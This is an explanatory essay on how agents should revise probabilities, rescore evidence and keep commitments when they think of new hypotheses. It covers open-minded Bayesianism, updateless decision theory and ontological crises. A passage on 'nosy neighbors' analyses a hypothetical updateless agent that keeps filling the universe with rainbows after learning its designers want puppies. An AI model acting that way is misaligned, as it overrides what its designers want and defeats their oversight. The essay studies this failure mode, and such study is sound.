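Arguments about the best plan fail because an agent cannot list the ways in which its awareness might grow. It could not put "Jan might be a leftist" on the list without having already thought of it. An analyst could calculate the expectation for the agent, using probabilities that extend the agent's own, and this would lead back to Conservatism. Pettigrew objects that this calculation assumes the old probabilities are the right starting point, which is the question at issue.

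The Weak Reflection Principle requires an agent's present probability to be some weighted average of the probabilities it might adopt later. Suppose an agent gives "Jan is on the left" a probability of 0.5, but would move to 0.6 if it discovered new kinds of left-wingers and to 0.9 if it discovered new kinds of right-wingers. The agent could sell someone a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if Jan is on the left, then later buy back an identical ticket for at least 60p, losing at least 10p whatever happened. If its two later probabilities were instead 0.1 and 0.9, it would satisfy the principle, even though neither move makes sense. And since nobody can write down an agent's real plan for unforeseen discoveries, we can make any actual move to 0.9 satisfy the principle by imagining that some other discovery would have moved the agent to 0.1.

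Another betting argument does put a mild constraint on expansion. An agent that assigns probability 1/3 to each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative will pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per view, that return £3 if Jan holds that view. Together the tickets break even if she holds one of the three views, but the agent loses £3 if she is a leftist. Once it knows that this loss is possible, it has a reason to give "leftist" a probability above zero.

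Pettigrew concludes that the case for Conservatism holds only while the agent still accepts its old probabilities as a guide. A discovery can make the agent stop accepting them, typically because it realizes that it would have started with different ones had it known of the possibility. Usually this affects only some of its probabilities. Someone who learns of a new political view may doubt her old opinions about Jan but keep her estimate of how many white rhinos are left. On his account, no norm determines when an agent should stop accepting its old probabilities.

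This permits an agent to change its mind for no reason, and Pettigrew accepts that. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.4 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday, with no new evidence. Its total penalty is 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it doesn't. With 0.6 on both days, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, both lower. Pettigrew replies that by Tuesday the agent can no longer choose its Monday probability, and moving to 0.8 is not certain to be worse than staying at 0.4. That may be an adequate defence of a person who has changed their mind, but it gives little help to someone designing an agent, who has to specify when the agent should abandon its prior.

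### A default rule for a designer

Reverse Bayesianism is a sensible default for an agent whose hypotheses all exclude one another. The agent gives the new hypothesis a probability c greater than zero and multiplies every old probability by 1 − c. Suppose the agent that knows only of coin biases of 0.3 and 0.6 thinks of a bias of 0.5 before the first toss and gives it a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the other two biases each fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Nothing about a bias of 0.5 favours one of them over the other, so the agent has no reason to change their ratio.

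The counterexamples suggest when an agent should depart from this default:

- **The new hypothesis supports some old claims more than others**, as the party supports a warm friendship. The agent should work out how probable each old claim is if the new hypothesis is true, and average that with its old opinion.
- **Two claims that used to be equivalent have come apart**, as "a tenant" and "Bob" did. The agent has to decide which of them the old probability was really about, and background knowledge has to guide the decision because the probabilities cannot.
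- **The discovery refutes an old hypothesis**, as in the athlete's case. Only the survivors keep their ratios.
- **The old probabilities depended on the list being complete**, as equal division over three political views did. The agent may do better to set a fresh prior for the affected hypotheses and leave the rest alone.

Timing matters for the coin agent as well. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it gives 0.6 a probability of 99.87%. If it first considers 0.5 at that point and applies the default with c = 0.2, it gives about 80% to 0.6 and 20% to 0.5. The odds between its old hypotheses are correct, but the 20% doesn't reflect the hundred tosses, which fit a fair coin better than either of the others.

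## Judging a new hypothesis on evidence already seen

The hundred tosses should count in favour of a bias of 0.5, but the coin agent conditioned on them before it thought of that hypothesis, and it isn't obvious how the agent can use them again.

### Glymour's problem

The philosopher Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that this difficulty affects Bayesian accounts of science in general. Bayesians usually say that evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). An agent that has already observed E gives it a probability of 1, and it also gives E a probability of 1 conditional on any hypothesis it still considers possible. Bayes' theorem then becomes

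P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

so evidence the agent already has can't support anything.

The standard example is Mercury's orbit. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly each century, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this shift unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein calculated in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it. Physicists still count this result among the best early evidence for the theory. Glymour's other examples include Kepler's laws, which were known before Newton's theory of gravity and supported it.

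Opinions differ on how serious the problem of old evidence is. Sprenger and Hartmann, whom the blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes, rank it among the most troubling challenges to Bayesian accounts of evidence. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour made an elementary error.

The philosopher Daniel Garber blamed the problem on the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Einstein had long known about Mercury's orbit, but he learned only in 1915 that his theory implied it, and he could condition on that new fact. Garber's explanation fits Einstein's palpitations well, but it doesn't help the coin agent, which can immediately work out how probable the tosses are if the coin is fair. It also assumes that the new theory already has a probability.

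A more direct reply is that P(E | H) can mean two things. It can mean the agent's own probability for the sequence of tosses, which is 1 whatever the bias, because the agent is certain of what it saw. It can also mean the probability that a coin with a given bias would produce that sequence, which for a fair coin is 2^−100 both before and after the tosses. An agent can use this second probability to score a new hypothesis, provided it also has a prior from before the tosses.

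### Going back to an earlier prior

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) work out how an agent could judge a new hypothesis on evidence it has already seen. They call their approach open-minded Bayesianism, and it has two versions.

In the vocal version, the agent includes a catch-all hypothesis, whose prior τ and likelihood x(E) are symbols without numerical values. The coin agent's two biases then have priors of (1 − τ)/2 each. After the tosses, the posterior for 0.6 is

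½(1 − τ) × 0.24^50 / [ ½(1 − τ)(0.24^50 + 0.21^50) + τ x(E) ]

The agent can't turn this into a number, but the unknown terms still cancel from the ratio of any two listed hypotheses. When it thinks of a bias of 0.5, it proceeds as follows:

1. Go back to the prior from before the first toss.
2. Divide τ into a prior for 0.5 and a smaller remainder for the new catch-all.
3. Calculate how probable the tosses are if the bias is 0.5.
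4. Condition the enlarged set of hypotheses on the tosses.

In the silent version, the agent leaves out the symbols and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being among its listed hypotheses. When it thinks of a new hypothesis, it chooses a current probability for it and scales down the others, keeping their ratios. It can use an earlier prior to make this choice but doesn't have to. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede that this leaves it unclear whether old evidence ever supports a new theory.

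The versions differ partly in bookkeeping. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) points out that any probability assigned now corresponds to some earlier prior. If the silent coin agent gives 0.5 a probability of 20% after the hundred tosses, it has in effect started with a prior of about 1.6%. The vocal version forces the agent to consider whether that prior is reasonable.

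Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid, in which the agent stays silent during ordinary learning and becomes vocal when it adds a hypothesis. They apply it to the hygiene inspector whose five dishes all tested positive. Contaminated test strips would make that result certain. If she gives all her hypotheses equal priors, contamination becomes 3,125 times as probable as rule-breaking.

She also has to redescribe her evidence. She had taken the results to mean that five dishes were infected, but now that she doubts the strips, she can say only that five dishes tested positive. An agent that expects to rescore its evidence should therefore keep the raw data as well as its interpretation of them. The coin agent needs only the number of heads to score a bias of 0.5, but if it later thinks of a device that alternates between heads and tails, it will need the order of the tosses.

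### Rescoring the coin

Suppose the agent goes back to the start and gives 0.5 a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.45 each for 0.3 and 0.6. A head and a tail together have a probability of 0.25 under a bias of 0.5 and 0.24 under 0.6. After 50 of each, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.5 is

(0.25 / 0.24)^50 ≈ 7.7

The prior odds of 0.5 against 0.6 were 0.1 to 0.45, so the posterior odds are about 1.7 to 1. The result depends heavily on the prior for 0.5:

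| Prior for 0.5 | Prior for 0.3 and 0.6 | Posterior for 0.5 | Posterior for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 each | 79% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 each | 63% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.495 each | 13% | 86% |

If the agent gives the new hypothesis, a 0.5 chance of heads, a prior of 0.1, its forecast for heads drops from 0.5996 to about 0.54. With a prior of 0.01, the forecast only drops to about 0.59. Any prior above about 0.06 makes the new hypothesis the most probable one, so an agent that sets the prior after seeing the tosses can choose which hypothesis comes out most probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest basing the prior on base rates or other objective information. For a coin out of someone's pocket, that would justify a prior well above 0.1.

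More data would make the choice of prior matter less. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio is about 730 million, and even a prior of 0.01 gives a posterior above 99.9999%.

The agent must reset all its hypotheses to their earlier priors before reapplying the data. If it updated its current probabilities on the same hundred tosses again, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 would rise from 794:1 to about 630,000:1 without any new evidence.

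### Hypotheses built to fit the data

Rescoring is risky because the agent has already seen the data when it forms the hypothesis. After seeing the hundred tosses, the agent could propose a device that always produces that exact sequence. The tosses have a probability of 1 under that hypothesis and 2^−100 under a fair coin. Even with a prior of one in a billion, the device would end up far more probable than the fair coin.

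One safeguard is to give the device a lower prior. There are 2^100 equally specific devices, one for each possible sequence, and before the tosses the agent had no reason to prefer this one. If the family of devices has a prior of 0.01, each member gets 0.01 × 2^−100. The factor of 2^−100 exactly cancels the device's likelihood advantage over the fair coin, so the odds between the family and the fair coin are the same after the tosses as before.

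A bias of 0.5 is much less contrived, but it might still deserve a penalty. If the agent picked it only because half the tosses were heads, it would have picked 0.53 after 53 heads. A fair score for that policy averages the probability of the tosses over all the biases the agent might have picked. If every bias is equally likely, this average is about an eighth of the probability that 0.5 alone gives, and slightly below what 0.6 gives, so the whole 7.7 to 1 advantage over 0.6 disappears. The agent is entitled to that advantage only if it has some other reason to single out 0.5, such as knowing that most coins are fair.

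The right size for the penalty is often unclear because nobody knows how many other theories a scientist would have been willing to propose. Held-out data avoid this problem. The agent forms its hypothesis using the first fifty tosses and scores it on the other fifty. If half of those are heads, the likelihood ratio favoring a heads probability of 0.5 over 0.6 is only about 2.8, so the agent gets a cleaner test but gives up much of its evidence. It also has to set the data aside before looking at them, and it can't reuse them indefinitely. If 1,000 worthless hypotheses each predict ten held-out tosses of a fair coin at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right.

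New predictions provide the same protection when there were no data to set aside. The device built to match the first hundred tosses must also predict the next ten, and if the coin is fair, it has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. But new predictions are slow to separate similar hypotheses. The agent would need about another hundred tosses to separate 0.5 from 0.6 by another factor of 7.7.

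The history of general relativity is hard to reconcile with the general rule, held by some philosophers, that a successful prediction counts for more than a fact the theory's author already knew. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. In 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Russia to measure the effect during an eclipse, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him, so the effect was not measured until 1919. Einstein did not reach his final value for the bending, twice his earlier one, until late 1915. If Freundlich had succeeded, the bending would have been old evidence by the time the theory was finished, but it would have fitted the theory just as well.

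The philosopher John Worrall argues that support for a hypothesis depends on whether its explanation is ad hoc, not on whether the fact it explains was already known. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match Mercury's orbit. Worrall uses the case of Uranus to show that even tailoring a hypothesis to the data can be legitimate. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. He had fitted both hypotheses to the old data, so it took new observations to show which one was right.

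### Convergence when hypotheses keep arriving

Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether, despite these problems, an open-minded agent is guaranteed to learn the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian has such a guarantee if it gives the true hypothesis some probability from the start: with probability 1, its forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities.

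An agent that adds hypotheses as it learns will still converge on the truth if the true hypothesis is among them and there is a limit on how many it will ever add. After the last addition, it is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth in its prior. But an agent usually can't tell that it has found the truth and should stop looking.

The silent version can fail if false hypotheses keep arriving forever. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent already has that hypothesis. New hypotheses that predict tails on the next toss with certainty keep arriving, and the agent gives each one a probability of 20% when it arrives. Each time, the agent's forecast for tails is at least 20% when it should be 10%, so it never settles on the right value.

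Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid version can also fail, even if the catch-all has a definite prior. New hypotheses must then share a fixed reservoir of prior probability, so most of them get very little, but one that fits the past data well enough can still dominate. Suppose the coin is fair, the reservoir holds 0.1, and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains. The tenth gets about one ten-thousandth. If it arrives twenty tosses after the ninth and fits all the past data perfectly, while every other hypothesis gave each of those twenty tosses a probability of one half, it gains a factor of 2^20, or about a million. That makes it about a hundred times as probable as all the others combined. If it gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, the agent will also give heads a chance of about 90%. That hypothesis soon loses its lead, but another can take its place after a slightly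 longer wait.

This construction depends on hypotheses that fit the data without having lower priors as a result. A prior based on program length would block it, because a program that reproduces twenty patternless tosses needs about twenty extra bits, which lower its prior by the same factor of a million. A limited reservoir doesn't impose that penalty by itself.

Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by giving new hypotheses no credit for old data. Their "forward-looking" agent keeps the limited reservoir, but it scores each new hypothesis on past data as if the hypothesis had made the agent's own forecasts. The hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior and can gain probability only through its predictions of later data.

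The proof relies on limiting how much the newcomers can dilute the truth. Let τ₀ be what is left in the reservoir just after the true hypothesis arrives. If a later hypothesis reduces the reservoir from τ to τ′, the agent multiplies the probabilities of all the earlier hypotheses by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ′)

When we multiply these factors together for a series of newcomers, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the product is never less than 1 − τ₀. If the reservoir still holds 0.2, all future hypotheses together can dilute the truth's contribution to the forecasts by at most a fifth, however many there are.

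The agent's forecasts therefore give the later data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. If the true hypothesis started with probability 0.1 from the reservoir, that fraction is one tenth. From then on, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the agent kept making forecasts that were wrong by some fixed margin, its excess loss would eventually pass this limit, so its forecasts must converge to those of the true hypothesis.

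The theorem requires that:

- someone proposes the true hypothesis at some point
- the reservoir has a definite size, and all new priors come out of it
- new hypotheses get no credit for old data
- some fixed rule determines, from the data so far, which hypotheses arrive and what priors they get

The sequences on which the agent fails have a total probability of zero, but the set of these sequences can depend on the rule. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an ordinary Bayesian agent also fails on a set of sequences with probability zero, and that this set can depend on its prior. They prove convergence only for forecasts of the next outcome and leave open whether forecasts of the whole future also converge. They do not address when an agent should look for new hypotheses.

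The second condition raises Earman's worry about the low priors of late theories again, but a low prior only delays a good hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis that a coin's bias is 0.5 were added with a probability of 0.0001, it would take about 450 further tosses of a fair coin, on average, to become as probable as the hypothesis that the bias is 0.6.

Giving no credit for old data gives up more. If the forward-looking agent thinks of a bias of 0.5 after the hundred tosses and assigns it a probability of 10%, the probability stays at 10%, and it would take about 108 more tosses for that hypothesis to become as probable as a bias of 0.6. Rescoring would have raised it to 63% immediately. The same rule would have meant that Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support in 1915, which seems too strict for a theory that nobody tuned to fit the orbit. The rule is more reasonable for an agent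 that generates thousands of hypotheses automatically, since some of them will fit the old data by chance and the agent may have no reliable way to tell which.

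## Acting and keeping commitments when awareness may grow

An agent often has to act before it has thought of the right hypothesis, and it may suspect that it is missing one. A patient who has had unexpected side effects before may doubt that a new drug's leaflet lists every side effect, and take an older drug instead. Rules for scoring new hypotheses don't help him choose, because he has no new hypothesis to score.

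### Choosing with unlisted outcomes in mind

The agent in Karni and Vierø's original theory of reverse Bayesianism treats its list of outcomes as complete, even if the list has already grown several times. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome, x, which means "none of the outcomes I know of".

In one example, two drugs can each succeed or fail, which makes four states. Adding x, a result the agent hasn't thought of, gives each drug three possible results and makes nine states. The agent can describe four of them completely. In the other five, at least one drug has result x.

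The agent gives every state a probability and every known result a utility, as in ordinary decision theory. It also gives x a utility, u(x), which is high for an agent that finds the unknown exciting and low for one that fears it.

Suppose the old drug has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, and has been in use for so long that the patient expects no surprises. He thinks the new drug has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of doing something else. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utilities are

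- old drug: 0.6
- new drug: 0.7 + 0.1 × u(x)

He should take the new drug unless u(x) is below −1, which would mean that an unlisted result is further below failure than success is above it. If he left out x and rescaled his other probabilities, the new drug would have a 78% chance of success, and he would take it however bad he thought an unlisted result would be.

An observer could detect this fear from the patient's choices. Suppose he would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one himself. If he considered only success and failure possible, he would take the drug he thought more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø treat his actual choices as a sign that he is aware of his own unawareness.

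Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled. Nobody can deliver x, "a result you haven't thought of", if no such result occurs, so the agent cannot rank receiving x for certain. They therefore infer its utility, u(x), from choices between bets that yield x only in the five states where something new happens.

Suppose the new drug turns out to affect some patients' sense of smell. The outcome x then splits into "loss of smell" and a new "none of the above". The four original states keep their probability ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism, and so do the five that involved x (each now a group of finer states). But the balance between the four and the five can change. If the four had a probability of 0.9 and the states that newly become describable get 0.05, there are several possibilities:

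| Probability that something is still unlisted | Probability of the four original states |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 |

In the bottom row, the discovery has convinced the patient that nobody understands the drug. A fixed amount of probability set aside for new hypotheses cannot represent this, because each discovery uses some of it up. In Karni and Vierø's examples, explorers who found new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure revealed new areas of ignorance.

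The theory does not specify how to choose the 10% or the value of u(x). It also uses one number for everything x might turn out to be, from a mild rash to death. Barnard asked, about the penny, what the likelihood would be if "something else" is true, and the same question therefore arises for utilities. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, instead represent the agent's beliefs without relying on a single probability distribution. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the theory with x to decisions over long periods.

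### Looking for unknown actions

An agent that suspects it is missing something can also look for it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) characterizes when looking is enough for the agent to learn to act near-optimally.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice, an agent picks an action in each state, receives a reward, and moves to another state with a probability that depends on the state and the action. The agent normally knows every available action, but in Halpern and colleagues' version it knows only some of them and can choose to "explore", which may reveal another. For example, a newcomer to a video game presses keys to see what they do, and a mathematician looks for new ways to prove a theorem. Unknown states cause less trouble because the agent discovers them by using actions it already knows.

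Let D(j, t) be the probability that the agent's t-th attempt to explore a state reveals a new action, if j actions remain hidden and all its earlier attempts there have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a phone becomes more likely to find it with each place ruled out, so D rises. A mathematician who keeps failing may come to doubt that a proof exists, so D falls. If the agent tests options at random from a fixed set, D stays constant.

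Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act almost as well as if it had known all the actions when

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this, provided the hidden actions could be better than the known ones. (When there is only one state, the negative result uses D(j, t) for the actual number of hidden actions.)

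Two similar formulas show why the sum matters. Suppose one action is hidden.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Chance of finding nothing in t attempts | After 100 attempts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | 50.5% | 50% |

In both rows, each attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before. In the bottom row, the chances shrink so fast that they add up to only about 0.64, and the agent has an even chance of never finding the action, however long it looks. If the known action gives a reward of 1 per step and the hidden one gives 10, no strategy can have an expected long-run reward above 5.5 per step, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and that its reward is 10.

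The general argument has two parts. The chance of failing on every attempt is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t). Each term is at most e^(−D(1, t)), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. In the other direction, suppose D(1, t) never exceeds some number c below 1. Then the product is at least

(1 − c)^(sum / c)

which stays above zero if the sum is finite.

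The faster the sum grows, the fewer attempts the agent needs. To reduce the bound on the chance of failure to 1%, the sum has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6. If the sum after T attempts is ln T, this takes 100 attempts. If it is ln(ln T + 1), this takes about 10^43 attempts. Halpern and colleagues point out that in cases like the second, a robot's designer should have engineers supply the actions rather than wait for the robot to discover them.

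When the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to act nearly optimally. It initially assumes that any action it hasn't tried enough times yields the maximum reward, which leads it to try them all. It also explores each state a set number of times, calculated from D, and then stops. It doesn't need the number of states or actions in advance, because it starts with low estimates and keeps raising them. It does require that a new action be at least as easy to find when several are hidden as when only one is.

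It also needs D, which Halpern and colleagues interpret as the agent's subjective probability of making a discovery. If a helicopter has a finite set of possible control inputs, testing them at random makes D constant, so the condition holds. In Perfors's terms, the missing actions are all in the latent space. Any formula for D is much harder to justify when a mathematician is looking for a new kind of proof. No finite number of failures can show whether the sum is infinite, because the sum depends on attempts the mathematician hasn't yet made.

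### Plans made before looking

URMAX can change its plan whenever it discovers something, but an agent that has committed to a plan may be unable to change it, or may have good reason not to.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, gives such a reason. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations, where a policy specifies an action for each possible observation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

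An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays, even after seeing heads.

This reasoning assumes that the agent had the relevant possibilities in mind when it chose the policy. An agent with a poor hypothesis space may choose a bad policy and then, because it is updateless, stick to it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that competition could make this more likely for advanced AI systems. In some conflicts the side that commits first wins, which pressures each side to commit before it has thought of everything that matters.

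### Alice and the crazy predictor

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either dare, by driving straight on, or swerve. One driver is Alice. The other is a predictor, who moves first but already knows Alice's policy. Alice's utilities are

- 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves
- −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares
- −10 if both dare and they crash

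A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever she sees, because he expects a crash if he dares, but he dares if her policy is to swerve when he does. Her best policy against him is therefore to always dare, even though she would be better off swerving if he ever did dare.

Now suppose there is also a crazy type of predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. (He need not be irrational. He may have made a mistake about her, or have committed himself to daring because of some principle of fairness that she hasn't thought of.) If p is the prior probability of the crazy type, then

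- always daring is worth −10p
- swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1

The two are equal when p is 1/10. Above that, Alice should plan to swerve if the predictor dares.

Suppose Alice hasn't thought of the crazy type when she makes her plan. She plans to always dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. Macé and colleagues compare three things she could do.

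A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and dares. But if she had learned of a rule that made the planned action impossible, she would need another way to choose.

An open-minded Alice revises her prior by working out what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start, had she thought of it. She then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. She swerves if she settles on 0.2 and dares if she settles on 0.05. Macé and colleagues call this policy ex-ante optimal, meaning best as judged from before the game. They take the term "open-minded" from Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism.

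The last option is a compromise in which Alice is open-minded unless revising her policy would let an opponent exploit her. In that case, she keeps to the policies that were acceptable before.

An open-minded Alice bases her revised prior on how likely crazy predictors were before she saw anything, so she does not condition on the fact that the predictor dared. If she did, she would be certain that this one is crazy, because a normal predictor who knew that she always dares would have swerved. She would then swerve even if crazy predictors were one in a million, and normal predictors, knowing this, would dare. Macé and colleagues don't prescribe a rule for setting the prior. They mention giving each type a probability of 1/2 as an unrealistic example, and think it would be slightly more realistic to consider how evolution or a similar process might have shaped her opponents.

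### How a normal predictor can exploit Alice

The table shows how Alice fares if she decides that the crazy type should have had a prior of 0.2.

| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The ex-ante optimal Alice loses 1 against a normal predictor because he can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve. He therefore dares.

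Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if there is a type of opponent whose best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that opponent than the ones it considered best before. They judge both sets of policies using the agent's new awareness. Here Alice's result against the normal predictor falls from 0 to −1.

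When p is above 1/10, no policy is both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. The only unexploitable policy consistent with her original plan is to dare every time, but the optimal policy is to swerve when the predictor dares. When p is below 1/10, daring every time is both optimal and unexploitable. The conflict arises whenever an opponent can reveal a possibility that changes the agent's policy in a way that hurts the agent against that opponent but helps it on average.

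Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. If Alice accepts her revised prior, she thinks the unexploitable policy has lower expected utility. It is hard to see why she should give up 1 on average to avoid losing to one type of opponent.

### Objections to open-minded commitments

In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that an agent who can revoke a commitment loses the benefit of making it. The reader argued that in ordinary Chicken, Alice should decide whether to commit using her current probabilities, including a catch-all for opponents she hasn't thought of. The reply was that a catch-all could make bad commitments less likely, but Alice would still have to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurs to her. This seems right, because a catch-all with a small probability might not change her original plan, and she would then face the same choice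 when the predictor dares.

Another reader argued that open-mindedness only shifts the race to commit. If agents revise their priors when an opponent behaves strangely, an opponent has a reason to behave strangely first. It could threaten an open-minded agent, wait for the agent to conceive of opponents who make such threats, and benefit when the agent gives in. The response was that Alice loses nothing by starting out unaware. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would still have dared.

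That response works if the proportion of crazy predictors is fixed. But an opponent may be able to become crazy by choice, by committing itself to dare. If 5% of opponents are crazy, Alice does best to dare, and the others have no reason to commit to daring. If the proportion passes 10%, she does best to swerve, which gives everyone she meets more reason to dare. An open-minded agent therefore needs to consider how many opponents are crazy now and how its own policy will affect that number.

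The same reader doubted that an agent can reconstruct a prior by removing its evidence about the world and keeping everything it has learned by reasoning. The two kinds of information may not separate cleanly, and nobody knows how to assign prior probabilities to logical claims for this purpose. Macé and colleagues list logical uncertainty among the problems they have not solved, and it also affects other updateless theories.

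They also leave open whether an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. It might do so if open-mindedness took too much computation, if it feared acquiring beliefs it now rejects, or if opponents found a closed-minded agent easier to predict and so took its commitments more seriously. To weigh these reasons, the agent would need beliefs about discoveries it has yet to make. Their framework doesn't include such beliefs, though Karni and Vierø's outcome x might be a starting point for adding them.

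### A prior that is broad but bad

The argument so far concerns a prior that leaves something out. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an updateless agent also needs to revise a prior that includes too much. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

A broad prior gives some probability to very odd worlds. Demski's example is a world in which lizards reward agents for actions in other worlds, such as refusing to pay in a counterfactual mugging. An ordinary Bayesian can largely ignore the lizards after seeing enough evidence that it doesn't live in their world. An updateless agent keeps choosing its policy using the original prior, so the lizards still influence its choices whatever it sees.

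He uses a similar idea to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn what its designers want. Suppose the designers are equally likely to want rainbows or puppies, and the agent will find out which before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they want rainbows and nothing otherwise. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies and nothing otherwise. Making whatever they want is worth (100 + 90)/2 = 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. The updateless agent therefore learns what they want, because doing so has a higher average value.

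Now suppose that each set of values also applies, with equal weight, to what happens in the other possible world. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If the rainbow values are the right ones, always making rainbows is now worth 200, because the rainbows in both worlds count.

| Policy | If the values are about rainbows | If the values are about puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make whatever they want | 100 | 90 | 95 |
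| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |

The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that its designers want puppies. It understands the evidence, but the evidence doesn't change its policy.

One reader replied that any Bayesian can have a bad prior. For example, an agent that thinks a god will reward it after death for not eating apples may never eat one. The reader's remedy was a reasonable prior that gives such ideas very little weight. Demski answered that ordinary Bayesians can correct these mistakes in ways that updateless agents can't, and that it is hard to rule out the nonsense in a broad prior without learning. Another reader suggested that for every world with lizards who reward an action, there may be one with lizards who punish it, so the two cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected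 an updateless agent with an ordinary broad prior to face many situations in which imaginary worlds influence it more than its knowledge of its own world does.

This is a good reason to let an updateless agent revise its prior, but it makes the limits of revision harder to set. If Alice can lower the probability of lizards because she has never seen one, she might use the same reasoning to raise the probability of crazy predictors because she has just seen a dare. She would then in effect be conditioning on what she saw, and normal predictors could take advantage of her. A comment on Demski's post described the original proposal as allowing two kinds of revision, one after becoming aware of new possibilities and one after reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Neither lets Alice use the dare as ordinary evidence, but in practice she may find it hard to judge how likely an idea was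 without being influenced by the observation that prompted it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch a proof that an agent choosing its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. The proof evaluates every policy with the same prior, so an updateless agent that revises its prior could lose this guarantee. Alice's prior changes when she thinks of crazy predictors, so the result doesn't show that she would be content to leave her later choices to her later self.

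### When the new hypothesis changes the terms of the goal

Alice's utilities are about crashing and swerving, and those utilities keep their meaning after she thinks of the crazy type. Likewise, the coin agent still wants dollars after it thinks of a bias of 0.5. But a new hypothesis may describe the world without using the terms that define the agent's goal.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, its goal no longer assigns a value to anything. De Blanc calls the agent's model of its environment an ontology, and this problem an ontological crisis.

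A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors register, which doesn't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because the designer usually wants to change something in the world, and a sensor reading or reward signal is only a stand-in for that change.

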